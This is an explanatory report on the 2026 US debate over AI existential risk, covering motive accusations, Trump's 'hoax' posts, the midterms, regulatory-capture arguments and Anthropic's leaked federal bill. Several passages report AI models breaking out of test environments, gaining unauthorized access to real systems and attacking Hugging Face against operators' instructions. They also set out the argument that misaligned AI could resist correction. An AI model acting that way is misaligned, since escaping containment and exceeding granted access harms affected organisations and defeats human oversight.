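# Motives in the US AI Debate: Existential-Risk Claims, the 2026 Midterms and Industrial Policy

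## What do the sides in the American AI debate accuse each other of?

Since 2023, scientists, company executives and politicians in the United States have argued over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and what the government should do about it. They also argue about each other's motives. President Donald Trump calls the warnings a hoax and part of a conspiracy. His critics reply that he and his allies have a financial and electoral stake in an AI boom. Both charges are about motives, which don't determine whether either side is right.

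### The claim that AI could end humanity

Existential-risk framing means presenting AI policy as a matter of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Its best-known text is a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that ranks "the risk of extinction from AI" with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signers listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the usual argument behind the statement, developers build systems that outdo people at most intellectual work, including building better AI. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make such systems pursue the goals their makers intended. A system with the wrong goals and enough ability could resist correction, and people might not get a second chance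 to fix it.

Most of what Americans dislike about AI is more immediate than the risk of extinction. A Gallup survey cited in Semafor's *AI assumes larger role in US elections* found that 70% of Americans oppose data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, in their own area. Voters increasingly blame AI for their electricity bills, according to Jewish World Review's *AI reshaping politics*. Others worry about their jobs or about what chatbots do to children. People can observe and count these harms as they happen, and later laws can sometimes repair them, but there are no past cases of human extinction to count. The remedies also differ, because refusing a permit for a data center in one county doesn't stop someone from training a model in the next state.

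Politicians often conflate these worries. In a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, read aloud an old statement in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called superhuman machine intelligence probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, said that employment was surely not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was.

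### How the subject reached Washington

At the same hearing, Altman proposed that the government might license and test AI models above some threshold of capability. The extinction statement came out two weeks later. The Biden administration issued an executive order on AI oversight, which Trump revoked on returning to office in 2025. According to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), more than sixteen months then passed before he issued a fuller order, in June 2026. In December 2025 he signed an order aimed at curbing state AI laws, though Mills (2026), in *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*, described California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois as pressing ahead anyway. In July 2026 OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for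 slower development, Altman agreed with him, and Trump responded with the "hoax" posts that turned the question into a midterm dispute. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, calls the November election the first general-election test for AI political money. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and the groups that had spent on AI said they would return in 2028.

The December 2025 order is part of a long fight over preemption, meaning a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same matter. Nutrition labels, for example, are the same in every state because federal law forbids states to require different ones. Many AI investors want a single national rule for AI too. Opponents object that a weak national rule would override stronger state ones.

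### Who is arguing

The Trump administration favors fast construction and light rules. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed the president's September posts, while Democrats called on Congress to act, according to Stan (2026) in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. But Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) describes administration officials quietly splitting over whether to rein the technology in. Several senior Republicans in Congress share Trump's suspicion of the warnings, but Hallas (2026), in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*, saw the president heading for a fight with both Congress and industry leaders.

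Populists on both the left and the right distrust the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, told CBS News (2026) that AI's potential danger is "probably greater" than that of nuclear weapons. Digital Journal's *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare US left-right alignment* (2026) reports that he and Steve Bannon, a populist on the right and once Trump's chief strategist, both spoke at a Washington conference in September 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks from powerful technologies, hosted the conference. It and the Center for AI Safety are two of the safety groups in the debate.

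The companies disagree with each other. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI run firms that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and all three have called for more government oversight. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, calls the risks overblown. Among venture investors, who buy stakes in young companies, Andreessen Horowitz is the most politically important. Semafor reported that it was the largest donor in the midterms as of that spring.

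### Four accusations

**The warnings are an election tactic.** Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Basu (2026) reported in *"I am the Hoax Buster"* that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks and Sacks's podcast co-hosts suggested the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI (models that anyone may download). Sacks has also spoken of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. The commentator Stone (2026) argues in *The Democrats Push AI Panic Ahead of the Midterms* that Democrats need the votes of young Americans, who are wary of AI, and that fear may bring them out. The charge mixes a claim about timing with a claim about belief, but a Democrat could sincerely believe a warning and still time it for the election.

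**The warnings are a business tactic.** Critics usually call this regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. For example, if a town let its established taxi owners decide how many new taxi permits to issue, they would talk about passenger safety, perhaps sincerely, and issue very few. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

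Three Republican senators made versions of this charge to a reporter for Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026). Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, saw "rent-seeking", which means using politics to win income a firm could not earn in open competition. Rick Scott of Florida said companies often asked him for regulation when he was governor, and that they meant "I don't want any competition". Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether AI companies were creating demand for security products they would later sell.

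Cruz and Scott think the rules would protect the big firms, but Trump thinks strong rules would ruin them. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Which view is closer to the truth depends on the rule, since a license that costs a big firm little may put a startup out of business, while a halt to training hurts the big firm most.

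Anthropic rejects the charge. Its co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Amodei issued a rebuttal and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side. But people who want regulation also distrust the companies. Marcus told the senators in 2023 that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and that the sums at stake were a reason not to trust them. He wanted independent scientists to inspect the systems before release.

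**The opposing accusation is that dismissing the warnings protects investors and donors.** Basu says the boom offers Trump a rising stock market, data centers and power plants he can point to, and rich men competing for his attention. Stocks slipped on the morning of his posts because a slower buildout would mean fewer orders for chips and construction materials, so a president who wants high share prices has a reason to dislike talk of slowing down. Sacks is a venture capitalist. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) also argues that the administration can present any slowdown as a danger to the country by treating American technological primacy as a matter of national security.

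Much of the charge's force comes from campaign money, most of which moves through super PACs. These groups may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but they may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* describes one, Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It had raised $125 million to oppose candidates of both parties who favor regulation, following a model the cryptocurrency industry tried in 2024. Such spending shows what the donors want, but not whether they want it to benefit their investments or because they think regulation would do harm. It also doesn't show whether the politicians they help would have voted differently without them.

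**Politicians on both sides say what polls or funders reward.** For Democrats, polls and funders can favor different positions. Futurism (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that party strategists had advised candidates not to antagonize pro-AI groups with more than $300 million to spend, although polls show that regulating AI is very popular. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez gave the opposite advice and predicted that the industry's money would "end up being toxic anyway" (Good Morning America, 2026). Both pieces of advice are about winning, but a candidate who followed either might also believe what she said, and voters could not tell from her speeches alone. The industry also has no single position for a politician to sell out to, because AI groups have paid for attacks on both candidates who support new AI laws and candidates who oppose them.

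All four accusations could be true at once. For example, a company can exaggerate a danger to shut out rivals while a president plays down the same danger to please investors.

### What a motive proves

Even if one of these accusations is correct, it does not settle whether AI threatens humanity. Judging a claim true or false solely by its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy, which the handbook chapter *Genetic Fallacy* (2018) classes as a fallacy of relevance. The philosopher Boudry gives the example of people who argue against today's smoking bans on the grounds that Nazi Germany had them. Their argument fails because independent evidence shows that smoking is harmful.

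The example works because the evidence on smoking is overwhelming. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) makes this point about religion, arguing that origins would be irrelevant if the direct evidence were incontrovertible, but often it isn't. Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* describes a respectable form of reasoning from origins, which asks what best explains why a belief exists. If swimmers all along a beach come out of the water shouting about a shark, the best explanation is probably a shark. If they all heard about it from a man who sells tickets to the pool, that explanation fails. Many people reason about AI in the first way, inferring from the builders' fear that there is probably something to fear. The accusation of a business tactic challenges that inference by attributing the alarm to people who profit from it.

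Exposing a motive can cancel a piece of testimony, but it supplies no evidence for the other side. In a hypothetical case, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and then an expert raises the alarm. If the expert would do so 80% of the time when the danger is real and 20% of the time when it is not, the alarm is four times more likely in the first case. The listener's odds should then rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If the expert instead profits from alarm and would raise it 80% of the time either way, the alarm carries no information, and the listener should stay at 10% rather than drop to zero. The same applies to a chipmaker who says that all is well.

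Few citizens or senators can examine a frontier model themselves, so they rely heavily on testimony. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treats this as the problem of a novice who must choose between two experts and cannot judge their subject. He recommends indirect clues, including the experts' track records and interests. Nobody has a track record on human extinction, so novices have to rely on interests more than is reliable. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what the novice should do when every available expert may have a bias or a stake, which he thinks is common. This debate fits that description fairly well. The people who know the newest models best mostly work for the firms that sell them, and prominent skeptics include a venture capitalist and the head of a chip company.

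A listener can still check what a speaker stands to lose by making a claim. Saying that a used car "runs like new" is cheap talk, because it costs the seller nothing, so honest and dishonest sellers both say it. Offering a year's warranty at his own expense is a costly signal, because a seller who knows that the engine is failing would expect to pay for repairs. In politics, the equivalent might be a vote against one's own donors, and in business, support for a rule that hurts one's own firm more than its rivals. The loss has to be real, and a company that backs a rule its competitors cannot afford to follow may come out ahead. Even a real loss is evidence only that the speaker believes the claim, and that belief can be wrong.

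## Was the AI alarm of September 2026 staged for the midterms?

No document or witness that has surfaced so far shows that a party, campaign or donor started the AI alarm of September 2026. President Trump, his AI adviser David Sacks and several conservative writers have described that month's extinction warnings as an operation timed for the November 3 election. The public record supports a weaker account, in which a researcher who quit Anthropic took his story to a newspaper as well as to social media, his colleagues and then the heads of the industry largely agreed with him, and Democrats used the alarm once it was spreading.

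### From a resignation to a "hoax"

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday, September 8, and announced it that evening, California time, in seven posts on X. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) reproduces the first post with a time stamp of 12:04 a.m. on September 9, which probably explains why some accounts give the later date. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which developers feed a model enormous amounts of data to raise its raw ability. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far outdoes people at almost every kind of thinking. He added that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end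 of the decade.

Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he said the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure on it, but he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and he thought private companies should not be making that decision alone. According to Hopkins, Coxon also told *The Wall Street Journal* that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) later called him a safety researcher, but his job had been to make models more capable.

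News reports disagree about how many researchers gave the first warnings. Reuters reported two from Anthropic, in a story CNA ran as *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026), while Axios counted three in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, gave the first warning alone, and two researchers who still worked there endorsed it within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising systems that may outdo their supervisors, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned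 they are". Reuters probably counted Coxon and Hubinger, the only researchers Bloomberg named in a report Business Standard ran as *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026).

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). On September 10, as Trump was leaving Dallas, reporters asked him whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. His concern was losing to China, which he put about a year behind the US. In Bloomberg's account, he didn't mention Democrats or a plot. That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work and hoped others would do the same, according to people who knew of his remarks.

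Amodei answered on Saturday, September 12, saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The technology blogger paddo (2026) took the title *I Agree With Jacob* from that line. Amodei also published a plan, which Chen (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with the benefits he expects, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years, and the risks of losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. He writes that Anthropic had always tried to take a middle way by building the technology carefully and making safety something that companies compete on. He no longer thinks that spending more on safety is enough. He argues that developers must also "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities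 of AI models" so that work on preventing harm can catch up. The first of his two reasons is how fast AI had advanced since roughly the start of summer.

Amodei asked for slower progress, which he expected would "still seem fast". He did not propose stopping, and paddo described his proposal as a plan to keep building. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. In an interview released that Saturday, Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, and cited safety.

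The phrase "very negative forces" comes from remarks Trump made to reporters on Sunday, September 13, while he was in Ireland for a golf tournament at his Doonbeg course. The news agencies transcribed the remarks differently. Reuters put all three words in quotation marks, but in the AFP report that The New Indian Express ran as *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as ‘negative’ forces* (2026), he speaks of "a lot of negative", and "forces" is AFP's own word. He named nobody, but both agencies have him saying, in substance, that people were raising dangers that were not real.

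Over four days, his explanation for the AI warnings went from China to unnamed forces to the Democrats, whom he named on Monday. In one post that day on Truth Social, his social network, he wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on" against AI and data centers and that only China was happy about it. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also accused Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026) reproduces three more posts, which he sent within 20 minutes. In the first he called AI's critics revolutionaries for an evil cause and promised that "soon you'll find out" whom they were working for. In the second he called himself the "Hoax Buster". In the last he listed the AI warnings alongside Russia, Ukraine and his two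 impeachments, blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" for all of them, and hoped that "the Voters have seen the light!"

On September 16, Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had called Coxon's resignation "orchestrated".

### The case that someone planned it

Conservative writers had raised the suspicion before the president did. Two days after the resignation, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the affair had become "a lot more complicated". On September 11, Thorne (2026) posed a question in *The Birth of a Panic* that already used Sacks's word: "Was this new narrative launch orchestrated somehow?" She asked how an unknown man could dominate the news within hours when better-known people had been voicing the same concerns for years. She wrote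 that news organizations and members of Congress had amplified him "at dizzying speed".

The question is fair, and people with no interest in defending Trump asked it too. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in the *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon was repeating what others had already said.

The case rests mainly on timing. Coxon resigned exactly eight weeks before the vote. Stone compared the Democrats' sudden worry to "an October surprise in September", after the American term for news that breaks or is released just before a November election. Douglas Andrews, in The Patriot Post's *What’s Behind the Sudden AI Shriek-Fest?* (2026), added two details that he considered revealing. Kamala Harris, the Democrats' presidential candidate in 2024, had wanted the United States to "remain the global leader on AI" and was now calling for a slower pace. She,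 Barack Obama, Pete Buttigieg, Hakeem Jeffries and Ro Khanna were also repeating the same alarm at the same time. Andrews wrote that their real fear was failing to win back the House.

Further arguments that the alarm was staged concern funding and precedent. In November 2025 Sacks was already saying that a network of donors had manufactured fear of AI. The main target of this accusation was Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organization of the billionaire Dustin Moskovitz. It told Fortune (2025) that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view of them. Thorne quotes the physicist Andrew Côté as saying that "nearly every single moral panic in recent years is a politically funded operation". Hanson (2026), in *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria*, likewise treats the AI scare as a repeat of earlier crises that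 he thinks people used politically before elections.

The accusers disagree about who was responsible. Trump blamed Democrats and hinted at foreign interests. Sacks, according to Hallas, meant the industry's biggest companies, and his charge is mainly that they sought a business advantage. A company that wanted to shut out rivals would not particularly need a midterm election, so evidence for Sacks's version would not automatically support Trump's.

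### How much the timing proves

The eight weeks before a federal election make up about a thirteenth of the two-year election cycle, so a warning issued at a random time would fall within them about 8% of the time. If a staged warning would always fall within them, which is the assumption most favorable to the staging theory, the timing multiplies the odds of staging by thirteen. Someone who had given the theory a 1% chance should then raise that to about 12%, a large increase that still leaves staging unlikely.

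Even that is too generous to the accusers. Coxon's warning was one of many in 2026, and they picked it out because it was the one that caught on. If several people give warnings in a year, it isn't surprising that one of them does so in September. The calculation also wrongly assumes that only the election made September a likely month.

That summer, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Reports of AI agents getting into outside systems against their operators' instructions continued into the weeks before Trump's posts, according to The New Daily. People who had for years described loss of control as a possibility could now cite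 actual cases, though nobody had died in them and a break-in is still a long way from extinction.

Coxon pointed to these incidents, as did the newsletter Obsolete, which said his message arrived in the middle of a news cycle started by the Hugging Face attack. The incidents explain why the alarm came in September without assuming a campaign, although a clever campaign might have waited for such an incident before launching. They also help answer Thorne's question about why an unknown researcher got a hearing that others had not. By September 13, paddo counted 169 million views, 28 times as many as for the resignation of Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI and publicly criticized the company when he left in May 2024. That was also an election year, and the summer's break-ins are among the things that had changed since then.

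### Whether the warnings were new

A staged campaign should leave traces. Its organizers would have to coordinate before the launch, and the speakers would probably start saying something they had not said before. The message would favor one party, and the speakers would lose interest in it after the election.

The test for novelty counts strongly against the accusers. Coxon was new to the public, but the people who gave his warning its weight were not. Amodei has worked on the risks of AI since 2016. In January 2026 he published a 20,000-word essay on the subject. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. In June Amodei published another essay, in which he worried that government action was at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic released it with a legislative proposal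 on testing frontier models and a policy framework for people who lose their jobs to AI, and promised substantial financial backing. The company plainly had a political program that summer and pursued it openly.

According to AFP, Anthropic also called in June for a slowdown or pause in AI development, and Altman said in late July that developers might have to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition to the US government. In the days before Coxon resigned, Altman and other OpenAI leaders were saying that AI was entering a frightening phase that would be hard to control. When Senator Blumenthal read one of Altman's warnings aloud in 2023, it was already old.

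Both men had suggested slowing down by the end of July, but some things did change in September. Amodei writes that he had become convinced only "over the last few months" that safety research was not enough and that capabilities had to advance more slowly. The two bitter rivals also took a joint position, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) focused on how unusual that was. Someone looking for a new message could point to both developments. Microsoft had spent five or six months working on the draft code of conduct it published on September 14 to keep its AI models under human control, though the timing could look coordinated to a suspicious reader.

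### Signs of coordination

Coxon planned his announcement. Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* credits *The Wall Street Journal* with reporting his comments first and says that he expanded on them in his posts. Hopkins says the *Journal* published within hours of the posts. In either order, Coxon must have spoken to a reporter at about the time he resigned. People who resign in protest often do this because they want others to hear the protest. His contact with the reporter shows that he coordinated with a newspaper, but it is much weaker evidence that he coordinated with a political party.

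His colleagues' quick support is harder to interpret. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Marks spoke in a personal capacity, but people would say that whether or not their employer had encouraged them. What the three men wrote is better evidence of whether the company was behind the alarm. Coxon called Anthropic irresponsible. Hubinger said he believed the company was trying its best, but also that it had no plan for the hardest part of the problem. Both statements came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. If the company had staged the alarm, it would more likely have presented itself as the solution. Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer the Associated Press's requests for comment, and Amodei's essay appeared four days after the posts.

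In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon responded to those who doubted his motives by saying, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." He said that he had been at the company for only four months and that employees must stay for six before they can keep any of their equity. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the race would push it to do so later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

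Giving up the equity is a costly signal, though nobody has published what it was worth. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI. The slowdown he wants would probably reduce its value, but anyone who thinks that warnings of doom raise AI valuations will count it as a motive. His accusers seem not to have pointed out that waiting two more months for his equity to vest would have taken him to early November, when the campaign would have been over. Someone trying to influence the election could not have waited that long, but someone who thought AI might escape control by the end of the following year might not have waited either.

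The accusers have offered suspicion but little documentary evidence or testimony that the alarm was staged. Trump promised that people would "soon" learn whom the critics worked for, but he named no employer in his posts. Côté's remark about moral panics doesn't identify a funder for this one. Andrews relies on the Democrats' similar wording, which one would expect if an organizer had sent them all a script, but also if they were commenting on the same posts in the same week.

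Covert campaigns about AI do exist, and one from the same year shows the kind of evidence they can leave. According to Obsolete, marketing agencies working for Build American AI, a nonprofit sister of the super PAC Leading the Future, offered social media personalities deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to describe China's progress in AI as a threat. They approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influence in politics, and a staff member at one agency explained the scheme's purpose to her. She described it in *WIRED* in May 2026. That case has a recipient of the offer, a price and an insider's account. Nobody has come forward with any of these for Coxon's resignation. The comparison is limited because most secret arrangements don't involve approaching a reporter, and three months is not long for a secret to last.

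The newsletter Obsolete also argues that no astroturf campaign (a paid effort that poses as a popular movement) can get 100 million views in a day, because if money could buy such reach, the AI industry would have a better reputation. This is persuasive about the size of the audience, which nobody could have guaranteed in advance, but it doesn't rule out that somebody planned the first post and then got very lucky.

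### Who stood to gain

Coxon's message was an odd fit for a Democratic operation, which should have produced one that helped Democrats. According to Hopkins, Coxon addressed his last post to his former colleagues, asking whether they should keep their heads down because the technology was coming anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. He was hopeful that American AI companies could agree among themselves on a slower pace, which did not require a Democratic House.

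The executives who joined him are unlikely agents of the party. OpenAI's president, Brockman, gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC in 2025 and another $25 million to Leading the Future. It would also be strange for the party to stage a national panic about AI while its strategists were telling candidates not to antagonize the industry's donors, although large parties sometimes work against themselves.

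Amodei, the most prominent figure in the campaign, also kept campaigning after the November 3 midterms. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), dated November, sets out principles for AI legislation and lists the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken toward them. Publishing legislative principles in November would have been of little use if the purpose in September had been to win House seats. One executive's essay doesn't show what motivated everyone else who raised the alarm, and Anthropic has commercial reasons to stay interested in regulation that have nothing to do with elections. But his persistence fits poorly with the claim that the alarm was staged for the midterms.

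### How Democrats used the moment

Democrats did exploit the alarm. Harris said that industry leaders had backed the idea of slowing down "over the weekend", so she was writing after Amodei's essay and the endorsements by Altman and Musk. "We must responsibly slow the pace of frontier AI development," she wrote, presenting this as something the public and many AI researchers already wanted. Obama had spoken up by September 13, because the *New York Post* ran an opinion piece that day calling the Democrats' timing suspicious. Hillary Clinton told the administration to get off social media and "come up with a plan to enlist the Chinese". Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats and would be in line for Speaker if they won, also joined in.

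Harris was following the industry's leaders and said so. Other politicians reacted faster. Thorne was complaining about members of Congress on September 11, less than three days after the posts. Such quick reactions to the biggest story in the country are weak evidence that politicians knew about it beforehand, because a press office can draft a statement in an afternoon.

Andrews has a stronger case about Harris's change of emphasis, but he overstates it when he says that nobody can want both to lead and to slow down. The United States was a year ahead by Trump's own estimate, and Clinton proposed that China slow down too. The administration was itself planning lower-level talks with China on AI risks that month, as The New Daily noted. Still, Harris called for a slower pace when the idea was popular and the vote was seven weeks away, which suggests that she saw a political opportunity.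 She may also have believed what she said, and her earlier remark about leadership is little evidence of what she thought about extinction. Democrats as a party were not new to the subject either. Blumenthal questioned Altman about the dangers of AI in May 2023, when no federal election was near, and the Biden administration issued its order on AI oversight later that year.

Republicans were campaigning on AI in the same weeks, even though much of the anger about data centers came from conservatives. *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI* (Tesfaye, 2026) described four of the network's hosts, Greg Gutfeld, Jesse Watters, Laura Ingraham and Will Cain, pushing back against that anger in late September as data centers became a midterm issue. Sacks had appeared on Ingraham's program on September 16 and warned that Americans should not "hand the whole ball game to China". If an approaching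 election is a reason to doubt warnings about AI, it is also a reason to doubt these reassurances and the president's posts about the hoax, which ended with an appeal to the voters.

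## Do AI companies warn of disaster to gain regulation, customers or investors?

The record as a whole fits poorly with the charge that AI companies warn of extinction mainly to make money. Most of the large companies fought the first major state safety bill, and the warnings have been awkward for Anthropic's share sale. Still, the companies would gain from some of the rules they ask for, and a federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 would have made it harder for the government to stop Anthropic's own models.

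Critics suspect AI companies of at least four commercial motives for warning of disaster. The companies might want to shut out rivals through regulation, advertise how powerful their products are, raise their share price, or prepare the public for a bailout. These motives partly conflict, since a product frightening enough to justify strict regulation may also frighten customers and investors.

### Rules that shut out rivals

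Sacks made the best-known version of this charge in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. He was replying to an essay by Clark, the company's co-founder, who described his fear of the systems it was building. The Republican senators who spoke to Raw Story a year later also saw fear-mongering in the September warnings. Cruz thought giant companies were asking the government to "lock us into market dominance". Scott said nobody should be working on a product that would kill their own family. Budd wanted the companies to have their engineers work on safety without slowing down, because China wasn't.

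The theory behind the charge comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can keep out new competitors or hold back substitutes, which a firm can't do for itself. The public pays, but each person pays too little to make fighting the rule worthwhile. If a rule costs 100 million customers $2 a year each and the money is split evenly among ten firms, each firm gains $20 million a year, enough to justify hiring a team of lobbyists. Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads faced less competition from trucks.

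Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) made explicit that Stigler's theory doesn't require anyone to be insincere. In parts of the American South, Baptists supported laws against selling liquor on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, quietly profited because the legal shops closed. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He described the bootleggers as chief executives who wanted a government-protected cartel.

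Yandle's story suggests that a bootlegger's influence would show in the details of a rule. If the big AI companies wanted safety law as a barrier, they should have liked California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that applied to models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Amodei described that fight in a post on December 7, 2026. According to a Chinese report on the post, 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), he wrote that all the big companies hated the bill far more than ordinary legislation, and that he expected a veto unless at least one of them stayed neutral. He drafted several alternative structures for it himself, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments, and called the governor, who vetoed the bill anyway.

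This account comes from an interested party, and Anthropic's amendments also weakened the bill. The company asked legislators to drop a planned state agency and limit penalties imposed before any harm had happened. But a firm that wanted a barrier against startups would probably not have asked for a weaker one. Anthropic endorsed the law that California did pass in 2025, SB 53. Its heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a startup can grow quite large before they apply to it. Amodei says Anthropic then pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

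The charge is more plausible for open-source AI. A company that has published a model can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so a rule requiring developers to be able to stop a dangerous model is much harder on it than on a company that sells access to a model on its own servers and can correct or withdraw it. That is true even if nobody wrote the rule with that aim. Free models also undercut Anthropic's prices. According to 凤凰网, many of the angry replies to Amodei's post accused him of wanting strict rules for this reason, and one asked why the head of a private AI company was designing American laws at all. The commercial interest is real, but so is the safety problem with a model that nobody can recall, and either would lead to the same rule.

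### Anthropic's leaked bill

The most useful evidence about what Anthropic wants is a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. *Politico* published the draft on October 16, 2026. The backlash put Anthropic on the defensive, as Gold (2026) reported in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, and much of it came from people who usually want the same things as the company.

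The draft would require independent evaluators to check frontier developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk to it within 72 hours. The developer could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

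*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that even then, Commerce would have to petition a federal court to block the model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that an order against a dangerous model would probably be harder to get under this bill than under existing law.

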